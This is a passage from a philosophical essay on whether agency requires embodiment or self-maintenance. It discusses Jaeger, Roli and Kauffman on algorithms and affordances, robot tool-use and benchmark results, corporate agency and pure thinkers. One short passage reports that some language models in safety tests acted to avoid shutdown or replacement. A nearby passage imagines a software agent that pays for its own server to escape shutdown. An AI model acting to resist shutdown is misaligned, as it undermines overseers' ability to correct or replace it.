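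One could draw a similar boundary for a bacterium looking for sugar, so staying viable does not by itself distinguish the robot from the bacterium. The bacterium, however, turns part of the sugar into new cell material. The robot's battery moves the arm, and the arm puts in the next battery, but neither makes the other, and charging does not repair a worn joint.

A robot lacks a bacterium's ability to build itself. This distinguishes the two more reliably than what happens when they run out of energy. A robot with a flat battery merely stops, while a starved bacterium often ceases to exist, but some bacteria use their ability to build themselves to form spores, which can lie dormant for years and then revive.

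A recommender that makes money for its company seems to be part of a larger loop. When its recommendations keep people watching longer, the company earns more from advertising and spends some of that money on electricity and new servers to run the recommender. If the recommender did its job badly, the company might replace it, so its behaviour does affect whether it continues to exist.

If anything in this example maintains itself, it is the company, not the recommender. The role of human interests in this loop matters little, since wheat is an organism even though farmers sow it for people to eat. But wheat also makes its own leaves and roots, whereas the recommender makes no part of a server and doesn't regulate the loop. A program that learns only from clicks and watch time has no input about the company's finances, so it would recommend videos in the same way even if it were about to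 be replaced.

**A software agent that pays for its computing** can regulate the loop that keeps it running. Ma and Narayanan imagine an agent that earns money online, and it could easily be told to spend some of that money on its own server. With 100 euros in its account and a bill of five euros a day, it has 20 days to find more work. It could act in time to avoid a shutdown by turning down a job that pays after 30 days and accepting one that pays after 10, though it could also fail.

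Defenders of the biological view can reply that the agent only rents what it needs. People design, make, power and repair the server. People also buy food they did not grow, but their bodies turn it into muscle and bone, whereas the agent's money keeps a program running on a machine it had no part in making.

Software can protect its own operation without producing its own parts. In safety tests, some language models have acted to avoid being shut down or replaced. This behaviour could matter a great deal for safety, but it is not evidence of organisational closure, since a program may protect itself only because it cannot finish its task once switched off.

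The reply leaves unexplained why making one's own parts should count for so much more than paying for them. Individuality provides part of an answer, because a bacterium's own activity determines where it begins and ends, while it is unclear whether the software agent is the program, the running copy, the account or all of them together. This will be less convincing to anyone who thinks, as Fields and Levin do, that observers may draw an agent's boundary.

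### Goals other than survival

Organisms do not always act to stay alive. A honeybee that stings a person usually dies, and many salmon die soon after they spawn. In a footnote, Jaeger explains most self-sacrifice by inclusive fitness, the idea that natural selection can favour behaviour that helps an animal's relatives even if it harms the animal itself. He treats human suicide as a special case, in which people overcome a strong instinct to survive.

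Inclusive fitness explains how stinging evolved, but this explanation weakens the argument that goals depend on self-maintenance. A bee's goal in stinging cannot come from its own need to survive, because the sting kills it. If the goal comes from selection among its ancestors, then a history of selection can give a creature a goal that its self-maintenance does not. Training also selects some patterns of behaviour over others, so it might give a program goals in the same way.

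Jaeger replies that natural selection could not have started without agents, because it needed creatures that already maintained themselves and sometimes did something new. He may be right about the origin of life, but his argument doesn't rule out that selection added further goals once it was under way, or that training can produce goals in something that is not alive.

A more modest claim about survival fits the bee better. Perhaps only systems that maintain themselves can have goals, even though some of those goals aren't about survival. A person has to be alive to have a cause, even one they are willing to die for. This claim is consistent with self-sacrifice and with what Barandiaran and Almendros say about habits. But if some goals aren't about survival, its defender needs another reason to think that only self-maintaining systems can have goals.

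Jaeger also argues that a program always acts on behalf of someone else, because programmers supply its instructions, objectives and data. He applies this to language models too, since completing text is a task that people chose, however general it is.

However, the origin of a goal is not a good test of agency. Bacteria inherit their attraction to sugar rather than choose it, and Jaeger himself says that well-adapted behaviour often results from evolution. Biologists could also engineer a bacterium to swim towards a pollutant and digest it. Its goal would come from their design, but it would still be as much of an agent as any other bacterium.

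Barandiaran and colleagues have a better test. They accept that some norms, such as social ones, come partly from outside, but they require the individual to adopt a norm and to succeed or fail by it. They also suggest that the outcome should affect the individual. A new employee did not invent the firm's targets but may come to care about them and suffer from missing them. A recommender that fails to hold a viewer's attention may also be affected, since the training process may change its parameters. Unlike in the employee's case, though, it is hard to say whether the effect is good or bad for the program, as opposed to the company.

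### What it takes for something to matter

If "matters" just means "affects whether the system continues to exist", then it is true by definition that things matter only to a system that must keep itself in existence. But in that sense, having a goal may not require anything to matter to the system. A chess program directs its moves towards checkmate even though reaching it doesn't affect whether the program continues to exist.

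If "matters" has its everyday meaning, a being with goals of its own plausibly must care about something, but the link to survival still needs defending. If an indestructible being that never needed food or repair could feel pain, its pain would surely matter to it, although no amount of pain could threaten its existence.

Jaeger would probably deny that such a being is possible. He thinks that having an experience or a point of view requires the ability to tell good from bad, and that only things that work to stay in existence have this ability. That may be true of every creature on Earth, but it is not clear why it must be true of every possible creature. An indestructible being that feels pain does not seem contradictory.

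This objection does not show that anything matters to a recommender, because there is no particular reason to think that recommenders feel pain. It also leaves the biological account of simple organisms largely intact. Even if a bacterium feels nothing, its need to maintain itself still explains well why sugar is good for it and poison is bad. But it remains unproven that self-maintenance is the only way to have goals.

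### Whether artefacts could achieve closure

The argument does not require agents to have evolved. Barandiaran and colleagues state that agency is not restricted to living organisms, and Jaeger told Brain Inspired that he does not rule out a device that maintains and manufactures itself. He thinks such a device would need a radically different design from present computers, and he sees no prospect of one soon. He considers chips modelled on the brain only a timid first step.

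Jaeger's doubts about present computers rest on a demanding notion of embodiment. He considers an organism embodied because its "software" and "hardware" are inseparable. A cell's DNA specifies the order of the building blocks in its enzymes, and the cell needs enzymes to read and copy the DNA. The enzymes also have to fold into the right shape, which depends on the whole cell maintaining its interior, not on further instructions in the DNA. But a computer program does not build the processor that runs it. An ordinary industrial robot is therefore not embodied in Jaeger's sense, although it has a manipulable body. Mortal computation would tie a program to one chip, but a factory would still have to make the chip.

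Software can imitate closure. Jaeger mentions cellular automata, grids of squares that change according to simple rules and can produce patterns that copy themselves, and programs whose operations rewrite their own rules. He denies that these are really alive, partly because the instructions and the computing environment stay fixed from outside. One could object that a cell does not set the laws of physics either, and that the rules of a simulation are the laws of its world. Even so, a simulated cell that repairs its simulated membrane does nothing to maintain the computer it runs on, which a technician has to mend if it breaks.

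Rubin and colleagues go further, arguing that no algorithm can fully capture closure. Mossio and colleagues described a computable model of it in 2009, but Rubin and colleagues object that this model allows a computation to run for ever. If every computation must finish, they argue, closure runs into the halting problem. Alan Turing showed that no general method can determine whether a given program will eventually stop.

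This argument is not convincing. No method can determine for every program whether it stops, but people can often work this out for a particular one. Checking a finite network for closure only requires going through its constraints and seeing whether others in the network help to produce each one. Many useful programs, including operating systems, are also meant to run without finishing. Rubin and colleagues likewise conclude that life is a process that does not halt. They call their conclusions provisional and accept that computers can simulate living things in some respects.

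Even if they are right about algorithms, a machine is more than the program it runs. A fully automated factory that ran ordinary software but mined its own materials and built and repaired all its own machines, including its computers, would come much closer to closure than any robot that changes its battery. Whether the factory counted as an agent would depend on whether it regulated its exchanges with the outside world to keep itself going.

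Chemistry may offer a shorter route to self-maintenance. Rubin and colleagues point to "wetware", which includes protocells and networks of chemical reactions assembled in the laboratory. They think such systems could show how early forms of self-maintenance arise, though they do not claim that anyone has yet built one with full organisational closure. Their view fits Jaeger's 2023 prediction that artificial general intelligence, if it ever arrives, will come from a biological laboratory.

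Rubin and colleagues also warn that designers inevitably build some of their choices into an artificial system, which makes it less autonomous. This loss of autonomy seems a matter of degree. Plant breeders have made choices about wheat for thousands of years, and the wheat still grows itself. If a protocell made its own enzymes and membrane and steered itself towards food, it would be unreasonable to deny that it was an agent just because a chemist had mixed the first batch.

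## Finding new uses for things: Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman on algorithms and robots

A living thing that keeps itself going also has to deal with situations it has never met before. Roli and colleagues build a further argument on this ability, concluding that organisms can find new uses for things but algorithms cannot, even when they control a robot.

### Affordances and improvisation

An affordance is an opportunity or obstacle that the surroundings present to an agent with certain goals and abilities. The psychologist James Gibson introduced the idea in the 1960s. A flight of stairs affords climbing to someone who can walk but is an obstacle to someone in a wheelchair, so the affordance depends on both the stairs and the person. Goals, actions and affordances change one another. A child who learns to climb can reach a high shelf, find a jar there and form the goal of opening it.

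Roli and colleagues are most interested in improvisation, or "jury-rigging". Someone with a leaking ceiling might wrap a cork in a wax-soaked rag, push it into the hole and hold it there with duct tape. The repair relies on only a few of the cork's properties, and nobody made the cork for this purpose. A car's engine block can serve as a paperweight, a tractor chassis or a wine rack with bottles in its cylinders, and its corners can be used to crack coconuts.

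Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman think general intelligence requires this kind of improvisation. They also think an algorithm has no affordances, because nothing matters to a system that doesn't maintain itself. But we can assess their argument about new uses separately, since we can ask whether a program could find a new means to a goal that someone else gave it.

### The argument

The argument can be reconstructed as follows:

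1. Nobody can list all the uses of an object in advance, because they depend on the goals, abilities and circumstances of whoever uses it, and these keep changing.
2. One use of an object doesn't follow logically from another.
3. An algorithm works by deduction within a predefined ontology, meaning a fixed set of categories, properties and operations.
4. So an algorithm can find a use only if that use already follows from its ontology.
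5. Organisms find uses that no ontology fixed in advance.
6. So organisms can do something that no algorithm can.

By "algorithm", Roli and colleagues mean any process that a universal Turing machine, an idealised general-purpose computer, could carry out. This includes neural networks.

Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman claim only that the number of uses for an object is indefinite, not that it is infinite. Lego bricks fit together in a vast number of ways, but the shape of the bricks determines what those ways are. Once the builder also has sticky tape and a cutter, the pieces and the ways to join them no longer form a definite set.

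Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman illustrate the claim about ontologies with a planning program. The program could infer that an engine block will open a coconut if its programmer had told it that the block has hard, sharp corners, that breakable things break when they hit such corners, and that coconuts are breakable. They would not count this as finding a new use, because the conclusion was already implicit in what the programmer supplied.

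### The robot and the coconut

A robot encounters real objects whose properties no programmer has written down, so it might seem better able than an algorithm alone to find new uses for them. Roli and colleagues imagine a robot that has to open a coconut. Throwing the coconut at a wall doesn't work, and the only tool available is an engine block that the robot has been using as a paperweight.

The robot can move about at random. It may bump into the block and register that it is hard and sharp, or it may push the block to the left. Only the first discovery is useful, but the robot can't tell, because it doesn't know that it should be looking for something hard and sharp. Opening the coconut may also require several coordinated steps. The robot gets no sign of progress until the coconut opens, so it cannot improve gradually, and Roli and colleagues conclude that it would have to rely on luck.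 If its programmer had supplied the missing knowledge, the robot might succeed, but the use would no longer be new.

Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman therefore argue that a body is not sufficient for agency. The robot has sensors, motors and a real environment, and can learn to walk by trial and error, but they deny that it can exploit new affordances. On their account, it lacks the self-maintaining organisation of a living thing, which more limbs or cameras would not supply.

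### Whether uses that nobody can list are beyond computation

A program can often recognise things that nobody could list. No one can list every kind of junk e-mail that people will ever send, but a filter trained on examples can catch many new kinds. Similarly, a robot doesn't need a list of an engine block's uses to open a coconut with it if the robot can try something and check whether the coconut is open.

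For a particular robot with a particular goal, a list of uses even exists, in a sense. Suppose the robot's arm has six joints, and at each moment it can turn each joint forwards, turn it backwards or hold it still. That gives 3⁶ = 729 possible commands at each moment, and 729¹⁰⁰, or about 10²⁸⁶, possible sequences over 100 moments. Every way the arm could use the block in that time is one of these sequences, and a simple program could generate them all given enough time.

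No computer could ever finish this list, but that limit is practical rather than logical. Rapaport (2023) makes the same distinction in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, replying to Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith's argument that artificial general intelligence is impossible because nobody can perfectly model the human brain and nervous system. Rapaport answers that they show only that this is practically impossible with current mathematical techniques. Roli and colleagues need to show logical impossibility, since they conclude that no algorithm could perform everything an organism does.

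Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman could reply that a sequence of movements isn't a use until someone sees what it is good for. This is fair when the goal is open, as it is for someone wondering what to do with an old engine block. But in the coconut example the goal is fixed, and checking the coconut is enough to tell which sequences worked.

The practical difficulty remains, but organisms face it too. Suppose opening the coconut takes three steps, and the robot has ten options at each. If it learns only whether the coconut opened, it may have to try all 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 combinations. If it can recognise each correct step as it goes, it needs at most 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 attempts. A person with no relevant knowledge and no signs of progress would also face 1,000 combinations. People do better because they know that hard things break shells and notice when a shell starts to crack, and a robot could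 have both advantages.

The claim that no use follows from another is true but proves little. A paperweight only needs to be heavy, so someone who knows that an engine block is a good paperweight can't infer that it will open coconuts. But both uses follow from the block's weight, shape and hardness, together with the laws of physics and some facts about paper and coconuts. A physics simulator with this information could show that a coconut breaks on the block's corner, even if its programmer had never thought of putting the two together.

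Roli and colleagues would say that this use was implicit in the simulator. If so, "implicit" covers every effect of the physics the programmer included, far more than anyone could have foreseen, and the limit matters only where the simulator leaves something out.

### Whether learning escapes a fixed ontology

Roli and colleagues anticipate the objection that deep-learning programs add to their own ontology by finding correlations that nobody specified in advance. They reply that the algorithm, the variables in its data and the training set-up still implicitly fix the ontology. Designers also choose the function that the program learns to maximise.

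A riddle from their paper helps test this reply. It assigns each number a value equal to the number of closed loops in its digits, so anyone who looks for an algebraic rule will struggle. For example, 8806 has the value 6, since each 8 has two loops and the 0 and the 6 have one each. A program that received only numerical quantities could never find the answer, because its input would contain no shapes, but one that received pictures of the digits could learn to detect loops even if its programmer had never mentioned them.

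A program's inputs limit what it can discover, but so do an organism's. Human eyes respond to a narrow range of wavelengths, and people can't see ultraviolet patterns on flowers without an instrument. Roli and colleagues need to either accept that people have a fixed ontology too, or explain why people can form new concepts from fixed inputs and a learning program can't.

Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman point out that designers choose what the program maximises, but this doesn't show that the program can't find a new way to achieve that goal. A chemist may work on a problem her employer chose and still discover a compound nobody expected.

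They also consider the objection that programs often surprise the people who made them. They answer that surprise only reflects the observer's limits, since a chess program's strange move still follows from the rules and its calculations. They are right that being unpredictable doesn't make a process non-algorithmic. But if a program finds a useful move that no person had thought of, it has found something new in the ordinary sense, whether or not the move was deducible.

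Their best evidence for the limit comes from simulated evolution. In Avida, small programs copy themselves, mutate and compete, and some have evolved into parasites. According to Roli and colleagues, the programs could live on a "new" nutrient only because the designers had defined it as possible food. They add that all such simulations eventually stop producing anything more complex. We would expect that pattern if the ontology were fixed. It is weaker evidence about robots, because Avida's designers made everything in its world, whereas a robot's camera can record things its designers never imagined.

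### Whether organisms exceed the limit

Roli and colleagues cite New Caledonian crows, which solve multi-step problems using several tools, and chimpanzees that learn to use tools. They think even bacteria must have some ability to exploit new opportunities, since evolution had to start somewhere. These examples show that animals improvise well, but they don't show that an algorithm couldn't do the same.

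No finite record of a crow's behaviour can prove that the behaviour is non-computable, because a program that stores what the crow did in each situation could in principle reproduce the record. Such a program would explain nothing and would fail in the next new situation, but its possibility means that the conclusion would have to come from theory.

Roli and colleagues draw on Robert Rosen, who argued that an organism has "no largest model". They compare this with Kurt Gödel's proof that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some statements undecided. They accept that scientists can always extend a model to include a behaviour it missed, but say that the process never ends. This may well be true, in which case no fixed model captures everything an organism might do. However, a program that learns also revises its model, so the comparison doesn't show that organisms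 differ from programs in this respect.

Roli and colleagues say that their conclusion applies only to systems equivalent to Turing machines, and they suggest that engineers might get round the limit by building robots from living cells. Better software wouldn't get round it, because more powerful programs are still algorithms.

The last objection Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman consider is that nobody may be able to tell real agency from a program that imitates it well. They admit that people are easily fooled. Douglas Hofstadter, for example, described a dot of red light in a San Francisco museum that seemed to dodge visitors on purpose, although simple feedback controlled it. They reply that their account of organisms rests on more than clever behaviour. It also explains how organisms maintain and repair themselves, and it lets scientists study agency instead of explaining it away.

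This is a reasonable defence of the claim that organisms have a distinctive organisation, which biologists can investigate directly. It is a weaker defence of the claim that algorithms can't find new uses. If a robot opened the coconut, Roli and colleagues could say that the solution was implicit in its programming or that the robot was only mimicking an organism. If they could say this about every success, no experiment could count against the claim.

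To make their claim testable, Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman would have to say in advance what counts as a new use. Researchers could choose the objects and the goal after a program's training had ended, check that the solution didn't appear in its training data, and give the same problem to people or crows. If the program did as well as the people or crows, it would be arbitrary to call their solutions new but not the program's.

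### Evidence from improvised tools

Language models often choose a sensible object for a task but the wrong part of it. Qian, Ha and colleagues (2026), in *CreativityBench*, used GPT-5.2 to build a catalogue of 3,816 household objects, with 26,238 parts and 157,427 possible uses. They turned some of these uses into about 14,000 tasks. Each task describes a problem and the properties of the available objects, and the model has to choose an object and a part. For example, the hard tip of a key can cut open a sealed box. On average, ten models chose the right object in 51.5 per cent of tasks, but the right object and part in only 19.1 per cent. The best model, Qwen3-32B, got both right in 25.9 per cent.

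The models did better when the use was a common one, which suggests that they rely heavily on familiar examples. But GPT-5.2 wrote the reference answers, and a language model judged whether any alternative was better, so a low score may partly reflect good answers marked wrong rather than a lack of imagination. The main results compare the models with one another, not with people. Even a perfect score would not refute Roli and colleagues, because every correct answer comes from a list that someone made beforehand.

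The same group then tested models that had to inspect pictures of a scene. In *Advancing Creative Physical Intelligence in Large Multimodal Models* (2026), the best model without special training found the right object and part in 24 per cent of 333 tasks, and GPT-5.4 did so in 19.2 per cent. Training raised a small model's score from 15.6 to 41.7 per cent, although the training and test tasks had no objects or scenes in common. The trained model also answered after about six turns instead of 19. An improvement this large makes it unlikely that the low scores reflect a fixed limit on algorithms, though the training tasks were of the same kind as the test. Neither study included GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026.

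Robots can now work out which properties of a tool matter, which is part of what Roli and colleagues say the coconut robot can't do. Akbulut, Satheesh and colleagues (2026), in *Creative Robot Tool Use by Counterfactual Reasoning*, started with a robot that could already do a task with one tool, such as pulling a puck towards itself with a toy hockey stick. A language model suggested properties that might matter. The system then changed these one at a time in a simulator, making the stick longer, heavier or less bent, and checked whether the task still succeeded. Length, weight and the angle of the blade mattered, while the blade's thickness made almost no difference. The robot then looked for these properties in objects such as a selfie stick and a walking cane.

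The researchers tried the tools with a real robot to establish which were suitable, and measured how many of those the system ranked at the top of its list. The system found 90 per cent of the suitable tools for pulling, 40 per cent for scooping sweets and 66.7 per cent for choosing a platform to stand on. GPT-5.2, which was given only a picture of the objects, found 20 per cent for pulling and none for the other two tasks. A vision model trained to recognise useful objects also scored 66.7 per cent on the platform task.

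The failures support Roli and colleagues to some extent. The system misjudged a toy shoe because the simulator didn't represent how the shoe would bend. It also missed about 4 per cent of the relevant properties because the language model hadn't suggested them, and Akbulut and colleagues point out that later stages can't recover these omissions. Sometimes, though, asking the language model again was enough. For instance, it left out the tool's weight at first but later added it.

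*A²-VLA* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) went further by having a robot use unfamiliar tools. A program based on GPT-6 Astra watched demonstrations with a few tools, guessed which part of each tool performed the task, and tested its guesses in simulation. When the task was to lift a keyring off a peg, the first part it chose missed the ring. It tried other parts and angles, including one that let the ring slide off, until it found a position that held the ring. Other tasks included cutting sand and moving a plate.

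| How the real robot was controlled | Average success with unfamiliar tools |
|---|---|
| Ordinary control model, with no guidance about the tool | 4.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra moving the arm directly | 25.0% |
| Control model, with the program's untested guesses | 22.0% |
| Control model, with guesses tested in simulation | 35.3% |
| Control model, with guidance from people | 47.3% |

The gain from testing is relevant to the coconut example because Roli and colleagues assume that the robot gets no sign of progress before it succeeds, whereas a simulator can show that the ring slipped off and which way the tool was leaning. The tasks were still much easier than discovering that a paperweight can open a coconut. People had already steered the robot through each task by remote control, using similar tools, and Zhou and colleagues say that their method works only when the task can be done with an adapted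 version of the demonstrated movement.

AI models can also design new tools for a robot. *VLMgineer* (2025) describes a system that uses a model to propose a tool and a way to use it, then improves both through repeated variation and selection in simulation. Each of these robotics teams tested its own system, so independent replication would make the results more convincing. The results are evidence against the claim that a robot must rely on blind luck, but they don't show that robots improvise as widely as people do.

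### Evidence from unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3 comes closer to a fair test of whether a program can cope with something new. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a set of interactive games that have no instructions and require no language or specialist knowledge. The player has to explore to work out how the game behaves and what the goal is, then plan how to reach it. People could solve all of the games, while the best AI systems scored below 1 per cent in March 2026.

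A program that wins the full benchmark's games by blind search gets little credit, because the scoring compares the number of actions it takes with the number that people needed. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) reports that an earlier preview had six games, with new mechanics at every level, and let a program take up to 96,000 steps in a game, which left room for a great deal of trial and error.

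By September, the best system could solve most of the benchmark. The size of the improvement depends on the harness, the software that passes information between the model and the game. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, September 2026) reports that the model scored 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness, which the foundation uses to compare models from different companies. With the Provider Adapter harness, which uses features OpenAI designed to manage the model's context, it scored 99.9 per cent. The foundation produced both scores itself, so they don't depend on OpenAI's own reporting.

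These results count against the idea that an algorithm can't tell what is relevant in an unfamiliar situation. In each game, the model had to find out which objects mattered and what it could do with them, without being told the goal. Roli and colleagues could correctly answer that a game contains nothing new in their sense, because its designers decide in advance what can happen in it, but this applies equally to the people who played the same games. The scores don't show how well the model would do with physical objects, which have many properties that no designer chose.

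### Evidence from mathematics

Roli and colleagues also use mathematics to illustrate what algorithms can't do. Andrew Wiles, who proved Fermat's last theorem, compared his work to exploring a series of dark rooms. He stumbled over the furniture in one until he found the light switch, then moved on to the next. Roli and colleagues regard each discovery of a switch as an insight that no algorithm could produce.

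But they accept that a finished proof is deductive, which weakens the example. In a given formal system, a program can generate every possible sequence of steps, starting with the shortest, and check whether each is a proof of the theorem. If a proof exists, the program will eventually find it. Finding a proof therefore doesn't logically require insight, though without something like it the search could outlast the universe. Inventing a fruitful new concept is a harder case, because there is no mechanical way to check whether a concept is worth having.

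AI systems now find difficult proofs and answers. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) reports results on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems. The best score was about 5 per cent in July 2025, and GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6 per cent in September 2026 on a corrected set of 43 problems. Epoch AI, which maintains the benchmark, then declared the tier saturated. But the people who wrote these problems already knew the answers, so the score measures problem-solving more than discovery.

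New theorems are better evidence. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI (October 2026) released 722 manuscripts by a model that is not yet public. Many include proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Anyone can run this check without trusting OpenAI or the model, although a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the theorem in the manuscript. OpenAI warns that the results without Lean proofs could contain errors, so they need closer scrutiny before they count as strong evidence.

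If the checked proofs include results that mathematicians would have needed insight to find, then either algorithms can have insight or such results don't require it. Either way, mathematics would no longer be a clear example of something only organisms can do. Roli and colleagues could still argue that people decide which problems are worth solving, and a correct proof doesn't show that a program can make that decision for itself.

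## Is embodiment necessary for agency?

One clear case of an agent without a body would show that embodiment isn't necessary for agency. Whether such a case exists depends on which of the four senses of embodiment is meant. The table below compares seven cases on all four senses. "Disputed" means the answer depends on a contested definition.

| Case | Physical implementation | Manipulable body | Navigation | Self-maintenance |
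|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bacterium | Physical, but runs no program | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Candle flame | Physical, but runs no program | No | No | Disputed: it melts its own wax but builds nothing |
| Industrial robot | Yes | Yes | Disputed: some arms only replay a path | No |
| Video recommender | Yes | No | Disputed: only in an abstract space | No |
| Software agent | Yes | Disputed: a cursor might count | Disputed: only in an abstract space | Disputed: it might pay for its own computing |
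| Simulated animal | Yes | Disputed: the body is virtual | Disputed: the space is simulated | No |
| Corporation | Physical, through its people and property | Disputed: it has only its members' bodies | Disputed: only in abstract spaces, such as a market | Disputed: it replaces its own staff and equipment |

Physical implementation, in the strict sense of running a program on hardware, can't be necessary for agency, because a bacterium is an agent and doesn't run a program. Every agent may still be physical. Miller accepts that everything known to think is physical, but treats this as a fact about our world and not as part of what agency is. Whether or not Miller is right, requiring agents to be physical wouldn't rule out anything an engineer could build.

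If agency requires navigating physical space, a completely paralysed person would not be an agent, even if she could answer questions through a device that reads her brain activity. Counting abstract spaces too would allow the recommender to qualify, along with almost any other program. The criterion could require skill at getting round obstacles, but that is a requirement on behaviour, and a system could meet it without a body.

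Self-maintenance is a more serious candidate, but it rests on the unproven claim that only things with needs can have goals. Most people who say that agents need bodies probably just mean bodies that the agents can move and use.

### The argument from action

The simplest argument for a manipulable body goes like this:

1. An agent can act.
2. To act is to change the world.
3. Only something with a body can change the world.
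4. So every agent has a body.

If "body" means any physical thing, step 3 is plausible, but the argument then shows only that agents are physical. If it means a body of one's own that one senses and moves, step 3 is false. A program that deletes a file changes the state of a disk, and a recommender that picks a video changes what appears on someone's screen, but neither has to move a body to do so. The argument seems convincing because it is easy to confuse having some physical effect with having a body of one's own.

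Miller's more careful version defines an intentional act as a bodily movement that an agent expects to result from its intention. Embodiment then follows almost by definition, because an agent needs something to move and some way to sense whether it moved as expected.

Some actions don't seem to fit this definition. In *Agency and Embodiment*, Himmelreich (2018) divides the view that all action is embodied into three assumptions. He argues that one can give up each of them, and that each time a different kind of disembodied action becomes possible. One kind is a proxy action, as when a spokesperson makes a statement on behalf of a president. Miller replies that the president still had to move to authorise the statement. Another kind is controlling a machine through brain signals. Miller counts the machine as part of the body and cites the philosopher David Armstrong, who went as far as to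 say that a person's body is whatever objects the person controls.

Defining a body as whatever an agent controls preserves the claim that agents need bodies, but the claim then means only that an agent must control something. The files a software agent can edit would count as its body, so the requirement would no longer exclude software agents.

Miller ultimately concludes that an agent needs only "a sense of embodiment", not actual embodiment. Miller considers a brain in a vat whose experiences all come from a simulated world. On Miller's definition, the brain is not embodied because it neither senses nor controls anything physical outside itself. Yet its intentions and expectations could be exactly like those of a twin who lives in the physical world, so Miller accepts that it has agency.

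Miller explains this phrase in two ways that are not equivalent. The first requires an agent to be able to interact with some external world, physical or not. The second requires an agent to believe that it is embodied, which is a much harder condition to meet. A bacterium presumably has no beliefs about its body, and a software agent that books flights could correctly represent itself as having no body. The first condition is more plausible, but the recommender meets it too, because its users exist outside the program and can respond in ways it didn't predict.

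Miller requires an external world because an agent has to compare what it expected with what happened. In a dream or mental arithmetic, Miller argues, forming the expectation is the same thing as performing the act, so the agent can never be wrong. This doesn't seem right even for arithmetic, because someone can guess that 17 × 24 is about 350, work it out and be surprised to get 408. People are also sometimes surprised in dreams. Miller allows that mental acts may be real actions and sets purely internal agency aside, so the argument doesn't rule out that kind of agency.

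Another test is whether people remain agents when their bodies suddenly fail. Miller thinks that someone who lost all sensation, including the feeling of their own movements, would lose control over their actions and could no longer test or improve their expectations. Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, distinguish a capacity from the chance to use it. A good poker player can lose because of bad cards and still be the better player. Similarly, they argue, a brain has no less capacity for agency when its body can't carry out the intended actions. But they also say that a brain needs a working body as its interface with the world, so their argument supports only the claim that an agent can remain one after its body fails, not that something could be an agent if it never had a body.

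Human agency develops through the body. Gangopadhyay and Pichler (2024) use the term "embodied cognitive agency" for the view that skilled engagement with the world draws on bodily capacities, both when a person learns a skill and when they use it. This may be true of people but not of every agent. In the interview *Artificial Bodies and the Promise of Abstraction*, Wolfendale (2021) warns against mistaking what enables human thought for a limit on all possible thought. He separates three things that a human body provides: something physical to carry out the thinking, a causal connection with the surroundings, and a practical feel for how to act in them. He suggests that a human brain could control an android from far away, so thinking and acting need not happen in the same place.

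### Corporations and borrowed bodies

A corporation can sign contracts, own buildings and sue competitors, but it has no hands of its own. If it is an agent, it may be one without a body it can manipulate.

Christian List and Philip Pettit developed the best-known theory of group agency. As Fourie reports, List defines an intentional agent as something with states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like things to be, and a capacity to interact with its surroundings on the basis of both. A suitably organised company, court or state can meet this definition. List thinks such groups are literally agents, since social scientists could not otherwise make sense of what they do. Peter French had earlier argued that a corporation's internal decision structure, made up of its organisation chart and rules, turns individuals' acts into a decision of the company.

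When a group votes, its decision can differ from its members' views. Suppose a company's rule is to launch a product if and only if it is safe and will sell, and its three directors disagree.

| | Is it safe? | Will it sell? | Should we launch it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director B | Yes | No | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the directors vote on each of the two reasons and then apply the rule, the company launches the product, although two of the three think it shouldn't. The launch follows from the reasons the company accepts, but most of its directors don't accept both.

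According to Fourie, the strongest sustained objection to corporate agency comes from Manuel Velasquez, who argues that a corporation's actions always originate in its members. The corporation shapes their intentions and carries them out. He later added that individual people really have intentions because they have conscious minds, whereas people ascribe intentions to groups only "as if" the groups had them. This later argument concerns minds, so it would apply equally to a corporation that had a body.

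Someone who thinks that agents need bodies could accept that corporations are agents and say that they act through their members' bodies. When a company launches a product, for example, an employee presses the button, so a body is still involved. But then an agent needs only the use of someone else's body, and a software agent can have that too. Ma and Narayanan imagine one that relies on a cooperative human to transfer funds.

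Corporations are a good counterexample to the claim that every agent has its own manipulable body, but only for people who already believe in group agents. They do not show that agency can exist without any bodies, since no existing company would do anything if all its members and machines disappeared.

### Thinkers without senses

A being that only thinks would be even less embodied than a corporation. *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (Chalmers, 2024) discusses such "pure thinkers", which have thoughts but no senses. One example is Zoe, whom the philosopher Uriah Kriegel invented to argue that there is an experience of thinking beyond sensory experience.

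Chalmers argues that a being that had never sensed anything could still have something to think about, because its thoughts could get their content from inference. The thought that there is no largest prime number, for instance, gets much of its meaning from what it implies and what implies it, and nobody has to see a prime number to understand it. Chalmers holds that these thoughts can be true or false in the full sense. He acknowledges that some philosophers will disagree, including strong externalists, who think that a thought's content depends on the thinker's connections with the outside world.

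Mathematics provides some support for Chalmers. Wolfendale mentions Smale's theorem, which implies that a sphere can pass through itself and turn inside out without a crease. No physical ball can do this, and at first no one could picture how it would work. Several mathematicians eventually worked out how, including Bernard Morin, who was blind. Morin had his other senses, so the example shows only that mathematical thought can go well beyond what a thinker has perceived.

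Even if pure thinkers are possible, thinking is not obviously acting, since thoughts might occur to a being that does nothing to direct them. But a pure thinker could direct its thoughts, for example by setting out to prove a theorem, seeing that one method was failing and switching to another. Anyone who accepts that making a decision can be an action should probably accept that this is an action too. The thinker would then be an agent with no manipulable body, though not by the textbook definition or List's, both of which require interaction with an environment.

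The case for software agents doesn't depend on pure thinkers. A program that reads and edits files has both inputs and outputs, so it is more like an ordinary agent than Zoe is.

### Criteria that leave out the body

Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders proposed three criteria for artificial agents in 2004, none of which mentions a body. Figà-Talamanca, in *From AI to Octopi and Back*, sets them out as follows:

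- Interactivity: the system affects its environment and the environment affects it.
- Autonomy: the system can act on its own initiative and not only in reaction to events.
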